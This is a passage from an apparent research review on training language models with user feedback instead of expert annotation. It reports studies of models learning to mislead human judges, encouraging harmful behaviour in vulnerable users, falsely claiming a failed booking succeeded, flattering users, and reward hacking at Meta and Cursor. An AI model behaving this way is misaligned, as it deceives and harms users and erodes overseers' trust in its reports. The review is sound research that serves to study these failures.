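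Annotation matters most in Jin and colleagues' test of reasoning. No public log contained enough real conversations about hard problems, so they simulated the users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators had marked each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the first incorrect step, for example by saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. Training on solutions rewritten in response to these hints raised Llama's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

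Jin and colleagues call this feedback lightweight and realistic because the simulated users never supplied the correction. But finding the first wrong step in a difficult proof or calculation takes mathematical skill, and here the step was identified by annotators who had checked every line. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where its mistakes are, but not that ordinary users would find them. It also suggests that experts could annotate more quickly, since a mathematician can mark a faulty step faster than she can write a full solution.

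None of the main experiments in these papers compares user feedback with expert annotation at the same cost. Their controls are random conversations, rewrites made without feedback, rewards that ignore the user, and GPT-4's scores. At the prices estimated earlier, $39,000 would buy about 1,000 comparisons by a contract lawyer or 29,000 unaudited pairs from users. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on each set and have other lawyers check the clauses the copies produce, without knowing which copy wrote them. An LLM judge would be a poor substitute for the lawyers because it could miss errors such as a void clause written in confident language.

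### Complaints about older models

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers partly because they lacked logs from newer models, and the older models in the logs were bad at using feedback. When a model in the LMSYS logs replied to a complaint, a reward model scored its second answer higher than its first only 58% of the time.

The age of the answers limits what a current model can learn by copying them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports that Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9 to 18.9 after the researchers trained it to imitate the answers in WildFeedback. Training it on users' reactions to those answers instead raised the score to 46.1, which suggests that the reactions were still useful even though the answers were outdated.

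The complaints may lose their value too, though more slowly. In the 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, resolved 70% of the real complaints without reading them, while Qwen3-8B resolved 26%. Reading the complaints also helped Gemini 3 Flash less, by 19 points compared with 27 for Qwen3-8B.

The claim that user feedback will surpass expert annotation concerns assistants much more capable than those in WildChat and LMSYS. Complaints about such assistants could be unusually informative, because the easy mistakes would be gone and the model couldn't correct the rest alone. But complaints could also be rare, if users don't notice the remaining mistakes.

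## Experiments on how well people judge answers

Researchers can measure which mistakes people notice by showing them answers whose quality is already known. They can't measure this from usage logs, because users don't complain about errors they don't notice. But most participants in these experiments judged answers to somebody else's request, so they lacked the knowledge that makes a real user's reaction valuable.

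### What people miss

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them so that outsiders couldn't find the answers with a search engine. Rein and colleagues, who built the set in 2023, tested it on skilled people from other fields. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these people spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later recognized as flawed.

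Users usually judge answers instead of producing them, but scores on answering questions can be roughly converted into accuracy at judging answers. Suppose people know the answer to some share of the questions and guess the rest. The outsiders' score of 34% then means that they knew 12% of the answers, and the experts' score of 65% means that they knew 53%. Shown one right and one wrong answer, the outsiders would choose correctly 56% of the time and the experts 77%. A fluent argument for the wrong answer could pull the outsiders below 50%.

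For 198 of the questions, known as GPQA Diamond, both experts were right and most of the outsiders were wrong, so a single expert would have done better than a vote among the outsiders on at least 44% of the full set. Few requests to an assistant are this hard. But GPT-4 got 39% of Diamond right when the benchmark appeared, and later models have improved substantially, so a user with such a question is probably judging a system that is more likely to answer it correctly than she is.

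People also miss errors they could have checked. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated that, of these errors, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less.

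A second experiment used 1,500 texts and gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked a sample of 300 for each kind of error and compared their findings with those of the crowd workers. The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count the cautious texts contained fewer, partly because they were shorter.

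The correlation between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated it was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since good answers may sound more confident. They also admit that their own error counts weren't strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023 and made more obvious mistakes than current ones, but there is little reason to expect confident wording to have become less persuasive. Confident wording also misleads most readers in the same direction, so a developer can't remove its influence by collecting more ratings.

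### Users and experts on the same answers

Users do much better on ordinary requests. On Chatbot Arena, the website behind one of the public logs, visitors compare two answers to their own requests and vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared these votes with experts' choices between the same answers. Users and experts agreed in 72% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79.4% of cases in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in another. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

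A version of the site for conversations about images produced a similar result. For *VisionArena* (2024), three PhD students each judged 100 of the users' comparisons. Leaving out ties, the students agreed with the users 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

If every comparison had one right choice and all mistakes were independent, the figures without ties would mean that a student chose correctly about 87% of the time and a user about 80%. Three such users voting together would be right about 90% of the time, slightly more often than one student. Many ordinary requests probably come close enough to these assumptions for users' votes to be worth using. The independence assumption fails for factual errors in confident answers, because users tend to overlook the same ones.

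The "experts" in these experiments were not necessarily specialists in the subjects they judged. The students in *VisionArena* judged answers about whatever the public had asked, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an earlier comparison of human and automated judges, counted 58 people as experts who were mostly graduate students. These experiments therefore compare users with careful, educated readers. They are good evidence that users could replace generalist annotators on everyday requests, but little evidence about whether users could replace a contract lawyer in judging answers about contracts.

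The public's standards may also rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study this, which is possible because visitors judge the same fixed versions of models over many months. If standards rise, a developer who pools votes from different years will underrate the newer answers.

### Disagreement among physicians

Specialists are an imperfect reference too. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations with rubrics. To check its grading, 186 physicians read models' answers and marked whether each met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks on 29,511 cases, most of which two physicians had graded. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

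The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all the marks were "met", and two physicians marking at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance in the usual way gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, well below the 0.589 that Akyürek and colleagues measured among legal and financial professionals. The tasks and criteria differed, so this doesn't show that medicine is harder to grade than law.

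The physicians mostly agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed on borderline ones. This pattern arose partly because the researchers used the same marks to measure an answer's quality, but a weaker version remained when they corrected for that. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a laboratory would gain little by screening physicians for strictness or leniency.

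Missing information made more difference. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. A 20% chance of disagreement, for example, would rise to about 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. A patient often has the missing information, such as her other medicines or how long the pain has lasted, and could supply it without being able to judge the treatment. But missing information explained only about 3% of the total variation, most of which remained unexplained.

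Screening matters more when annotators judge values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgments aren't preferences, because people asked for an opinion will make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of requests. User feedback has an advantage here, because someone who complains about an answer to her own question hasn't invented an opinion to satisfy an employer, but her opinion may still be a poor guide to what would help her.

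### Rating agreement as quality

People who ask for advice about a quarrel may prefer an answer that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models give such answers. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

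The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model instructed to be either supportive or critical.

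| | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, after support rather than criticism | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.64 points higher | 0.90 points higher | 0.46 points higher |

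The second of these experiments wasn't in the researchers' 2025 preprint of the same title, so it serves as a replication. In it, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower when told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. After the real conversations, participants said they were more likely to return to the supportive model.

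Training on these ratings would make a model more supportive, including in disputes where outsiders thought the user was wrong. The evidence is weaker for the real conflicts, because nobody had established who was at fault and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference in quality ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for support.

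Hiring annotators wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Participants who only imagined a dispute preferred the supportive reply at least as strongly as those who had lived through one, and a paid annotator who tries to judge as the user would is doing much the same kind of imagining. A rubric that checks whether the reply addresses the other person's side would work better, because the supportive replies mentioned that side less often.

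### Misjudging the benefit

Professionals can misjudge an assistant's value even in their own field and after using it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, revisited its early-2025 trial of experienced open-source developers. The 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI tools on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. Experts who forecast the result also overestimated the tools.

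METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

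Given the revision, it is unsafe to claim that AI tools slow experienced developers down today. The revision doesn't change the finding that developers in early 2025 were wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, and METR still warns that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. These developers could see at once whether code ran, but to know whether the assistant had saved time, they needed to know how long the task would have taken without it. A skilled programmer's thumbs-up may therefore be good evidence that the code worked but poor evidence that the assistant saved time.

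### What a model learns from people's mistakes

If people approve some wrong answers, training on their approval could produce more such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program.

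The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model made for the task and once with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. To imitate how people check programs, they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

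| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. In the first reading condition, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained reading model's answers included made-up statistics and quotations that readers found convincing. The trained programming model produced tangled code that people struggled to read, so they relied on running a few tests. Faulty programs often passed all of them. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier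 ones and still made more mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the reading experiment. The software had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to sound more convincing.

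The critics repeated the training against the Arena-based reward model, using full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they used the newer model with shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. They didn't repeat the human judgments or the programming experiment, although they noted that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack the full context too.

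Both results can be right about different situations. Readers did approve more wrong answers after the training, and the critics' work doesn't cast doubt on that measurement. But it gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training, with the full text available, would produce such answers as often. The restricted version still resembles some real uses, such as when a user approves a summary of a report she hasn't read. Time also mattered. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so part of what laboratories pay annotators for may be patience rather than expertise.

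A later experiment with a different measure had a similar result to the original. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In tests set in a marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Models that single out some users

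Unlike an annotator, a user usually reveals something about herself in the conversation, so the model can learn to treat her differently from other people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this difference directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write thousands of opening situations, such as a person telling a chatbot therapist that he was tempted to take drugs again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered, and in the two settings described here it also played the user and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama on the answers with especially high or low ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. They used a training method called KTO, which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad.

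At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful wish, and within a few cycles the model learned to do so. In another setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users gullible or dependent, and had the others reward honest advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. To see why, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 0.9 and honesty 0.3, while other users rate them 0.1 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented). Honesty towards everyone earns an average of 0.790, encouraging everyone earns 0.116, and encouraging only the vulnerable users while being honest with the rest earns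 0.802. Training can favour this last strategy even though its advantage over honesty is tiny, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

Existing safeguards worked only partly. In one set of runs, up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. The model's scores on safety tests improved, but its harmful behaviour hardly declined. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about the ticket in the booking setting, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

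An expert audit could also miss the problem. Among 200 randomly chosen therapy conversations, about four would involve a vulnerable user. If therapy made up only 1% of all conversations, a random sample of 200 from the whole log would most likely include no vulnerable users.

The simulation doesn't show how often real people would give the ratings that the researchers scripted. The researchers considered it unrealistic to assume that all therapy users reward harmful encouragement, so they tested a case where only 2% do, but nobody knows whether the true share is 2% or far less. The simulated users' vulnerability was also easy to recognize from their background descriptions, although the result held in a version that didn't call them gullible. Real feedback logs are patchier, since most people never rate anything and a developer would mix therapy conversations with millions of unrelated requests.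 Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

The experiment is strong evidence about what optimization does once such ratings exist. It also shows an advantage of paid annotation unrelated to expertise, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will grade it and so can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. The same distinction appears in the critique of Wen and colleagues, which Carroll also worked on. There, Carroll and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that the original experiment shows much about annotators.

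### Giving judges some help

Researchers who work on scalable oversight reply that people can have help when they judge answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, a language model that points out possible faults in code for a human reviewer to consider. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that this led to more truthful verdicts. Other methods break a long answer into parts that a person can check, or generate test cases for a program.

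This help targets the weakness seen in the programming experiment, where students could run the code but missed faulty programs because they tried only easy cases. A tool that proposed harder cases would have exposed some of those programs. But Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assisted judging hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that tends to miss the same errors as the model will approve the same mistakes, and a confident but false objection can mislead a judge as easily as a false answer.

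More recent work often uses automated graders instead of human judges. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. *GDPval* (2025), which compares the work of AI models with that of industry professionals on real tasks, includes an automated grader so that other researchers can score its 220 public tasks more easily. Such graders can apply expert standards cheaply, but one that agrees with experts on typical answers may still miss the rare error an expert would catch, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results with damaged answers suggest.

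An assistant could also show users a critic's objections. Beside the short draft, the web designer might see a note that a liability cap without exceptions may be void. If she then rejects the draft, her rejection is a better signal than her approval would have been. But the developer could have trained on the critic's objection directly. She adds knowledge of whether the objection matters in her case, which it might not if her client has already sent her the exceptions in a separate document.

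### When a user can tell

How far users can replace experts depends on when, if ever, they can tell how good an answer is. The examples below sort some requests by when users can tell.

| Request | When the user can tell | What her feedback can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an email to staff warmer | At once | Whether the tone and length suit her | Little, unless she has the facts wrong herself |
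| Write a script that renames files | After running it | Whether it worked this time | Faults in cases she didn't try, and whether it saved time |
| Book a flight | When the airline confirms it | Whether the booking exists | Everything, if she rates the chat before then |
| Draft a liability clause | Usually never | Whether it fits her project | Whether a court would enforce it |
| Advise on a quarrel with a friend | Perhaps never | Whether she felt understood | The friend's side of it |
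| Answer a graduate-level physics question | Never, without training in physics | Whether she could follow the explanation | Whether it is true |

For requests like the first, agreement rates from Chatbot Arena suggest that the judgments of a few users are about as useful as those of one careful annotator, and they cost far less. Experts add little beyond an occasional check for flattery.

The second and third requests depend on timing. The booking experiment shows how training can exploit ratings that users give before they know the result, so a developer would do better to wait for the script's error message, or to ask the user the next day whether the ticket arrived. The question should be about what happened rather than how much the assistant helped, because the developers in METR's study misjudged this even in work they knew well.

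For the last three rows, a developer needs an expert, a rubric or an automatic check for correctness, and can use the user's reaction only for the rest. The same request can belong in different rows for different people. A lawyer who asks for a liability clause will see at once that the exceptions are missing. Her complaint would cost the developer nothing, but the developer would have to know that she is a lawyer to use it properly.

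## What happened when products trained on user reactions

Several companies have trained live products on their users' reactions and published the results. Unlike the participants in most experiments, these users were working on their own tasks. But almost every figure comes from the company that ran the product, and companies choose which results to publish, so outsiders rarely hear about trials that failed before reaching the public.

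### Keeping people talking at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company used engagement as a reward. They thought that paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would be slow and expensive, and that annotators would struggle to say which reply was more engaging.

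The company behind one chatbot app took its training labels from what users did. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, and as bad if the user pressed a button to generate a different one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reward model learned to predict these labels from 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model that the company had already fine-tuned on novels, was not trained further. It wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

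In live tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether users would continue made conversations 51% longer. One trained on the same number of examples to predict whether users would ask for a different reply made them 21% longer. Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70% overall. Training on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while using a reward model ten times as large added about 5.

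A 30-day test compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user keeps the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. A developer who measured only conversation length would have chosen that model. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar mismatch among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long sessions with Zo later had fewer of them, although this was only a correlation.

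Star ratings were less useful because 84% of them were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. A model that only learned to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%. Engagement also depended on things other than what the chatbot wrote. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

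Engagement is close to what an entertainment app sells, so Chai could base the whole reward on users' behaviour. But the researchers didn't measure whether longer conversations were good for users. The same reward would work badly for the web designer's assistant, because a clause that needed five rounds of correction would count as more engaging than one that was right the first time.

### Hearts at Meta

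Meta tried training on a signal that users give deliberately. People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more of these hearts.

They chose the heart after comparing it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like an app may both give hearts and come back.

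Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which ones had them. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 requests. Each version's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. However, the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

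A heart applies to a single reply, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. To find out how much this matters, the researchers took an existing set of preference pairs, kept one answer from each and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on the single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. Training on ratings of single replies therefore loses little accuracy, if there are enough ratings.

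Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards. Two came from reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). The third was the predicted chance of a heart, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. In the live test, users sent each version at least a million messages.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
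|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain, 28%, amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the smaller gain's runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user may send many.

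The rise in goodbyes was reward hacking. People often add a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had earned hearts twice as often as average. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user whose messages were unclear. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but goodbyes nearly tripled at that weight too.

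The researchers describe the helpfulness score as falling by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because only differences between scores matter. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the larger fall of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the smaller fall corresponds to 52%. This loss in helpfulness is modest, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety.

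Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, and the trained models' replies became more cheerful. Han and colleagues conclude that the signal is mainly useful for improving tone. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This condition is similar to the minimum expert score in the earlier arithmetic on mixed rewards.

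### Accepted code at Cursor

A programmer who accepts suggested code has to work with it afterwards, so accepting a suggestion should reveal more than giving a heart reaction. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

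Too many wrong suggestions distract people, so Cursor wanted its model to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose it should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Jain's example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

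This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion below that level. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

To improve the model, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\right]$$

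Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the suggestion, *R* is the reward, and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ makes that suggestion. The left side is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the average reward, *J*. The right side is an average over suggestions from the current model, so reactions to an earlier version no longer give the right average. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A laboratory would struggle to buy judgments of every new version that quickly.

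The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new one made in the same time, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This is an improvement, since programmers would get about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. But Jain doesn't report how often the accepted code was correct, and programmers usually accept a suggestion before they run it.

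In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers mainly train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer well, but simulating the person giving the instructions is much harder.

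Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from people's use of the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for losses in ability, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues give neither sample sizes nor margins of error. An edit staying in the code is still better evidence of quality than a user accepting it, because the programmer has had time to find faults.

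Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, so the model could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. The share of replies with edits fell until staff noticed and changed the reward.

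Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work won't put up with it. This is plausible when users can see the problem and the developer records their complaints. But an unnecessary question may look reasonable to the user, and Cursor found that problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. The model also had many other sources of training. Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5, a later version, to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

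### When the users are the experts

Airbnb's customer-support staff use an assistant that drafts replies, and they know enough to judge the drafts. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 of these staff annotated more than 5,000 cases while helping customers in the United States. They marked which of the assistant's two drafts was better and by how much, said whether they would use it and why, rated the company documents the assistant had found, and listed any information it had missed.

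Airbnb already had a separate process in which people labelled old and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. This allows an unusually direct comparison between those labels and judgments made on the job.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on separate annotation | Trained on annotation during service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
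| Overlap between cited documents and those staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |

The system trained during service did best on every measure, but separate annotation alone produced 41% to 60% of each gain. The test cases also came from the new process, which gave the system trained on it an advantage. The practical benefit was clearer, because updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

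Zhao and colleagues also report that the new annotations were more reliable. Reviewers checked whether each label was consistent with the reply the staff member had sent, and agreement rose from 64% to 83% for choices between drafts and from 44% to 92% for ratings of documents. Consistent labels aren't necessarily accurate, however, and a person who labels a draft and answers the customer within a few minutes is likely to be consistent.

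Labelling at that moment mattered less than this explanation implies. In a second experiment with about 2,000 cases, staff labelled the drafts either while the customer waited or after the conversation. Agreement was about the same for three of the four kinds of label, but for reports of missing information it fell from 76.5% to 63.9% with the delay. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having the person who handled the case do the labelling, or from a better tool.

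Whether staff adopted a draft was a useful check on their stated preferences. Training on their strong preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only examples in which the staff member had also adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. A support worker may like a fluent draft but decline to send it if it relies on the wrong policy.

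Each of the four steps in making these judgments took a median of one to two minutes, and the medians add up to almost six minutes per case. At 11 cases a day, that is about an hour of paid work. The mean times add up to nearly three hours a day, although interruptions probably inflated them. Airbnb reports that the staff stayed as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate.

*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) reports that early customers of Adobe's business assistant gave no explicit feedback on 76% of interactions, and that one person supplied about 30% of the feedback Adobe received. An early version had an error rate above 50%, but users' survey answers and comments gave no sign that they had noticed so many errors.

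Maharaj and colleagues responded by classifying errors according to what users could see. They rate a wrong answer that looks right as the most serious, worse than an obvious failure, because users may rely on it and lose trust when they find out. They also decided to depend on paid people, with trained non-experts labeling large numbers of conversations and engineers who know the system studying samples of the errors. Airbnb's staff could supply good labels because they knew the policies and were accountable to the customer. Adobe's users were also at work, but many were asking because they didn't know the answer.

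### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

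OpenAI published the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the technical details. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data.

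Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The memory feature also made it worse in some cases.

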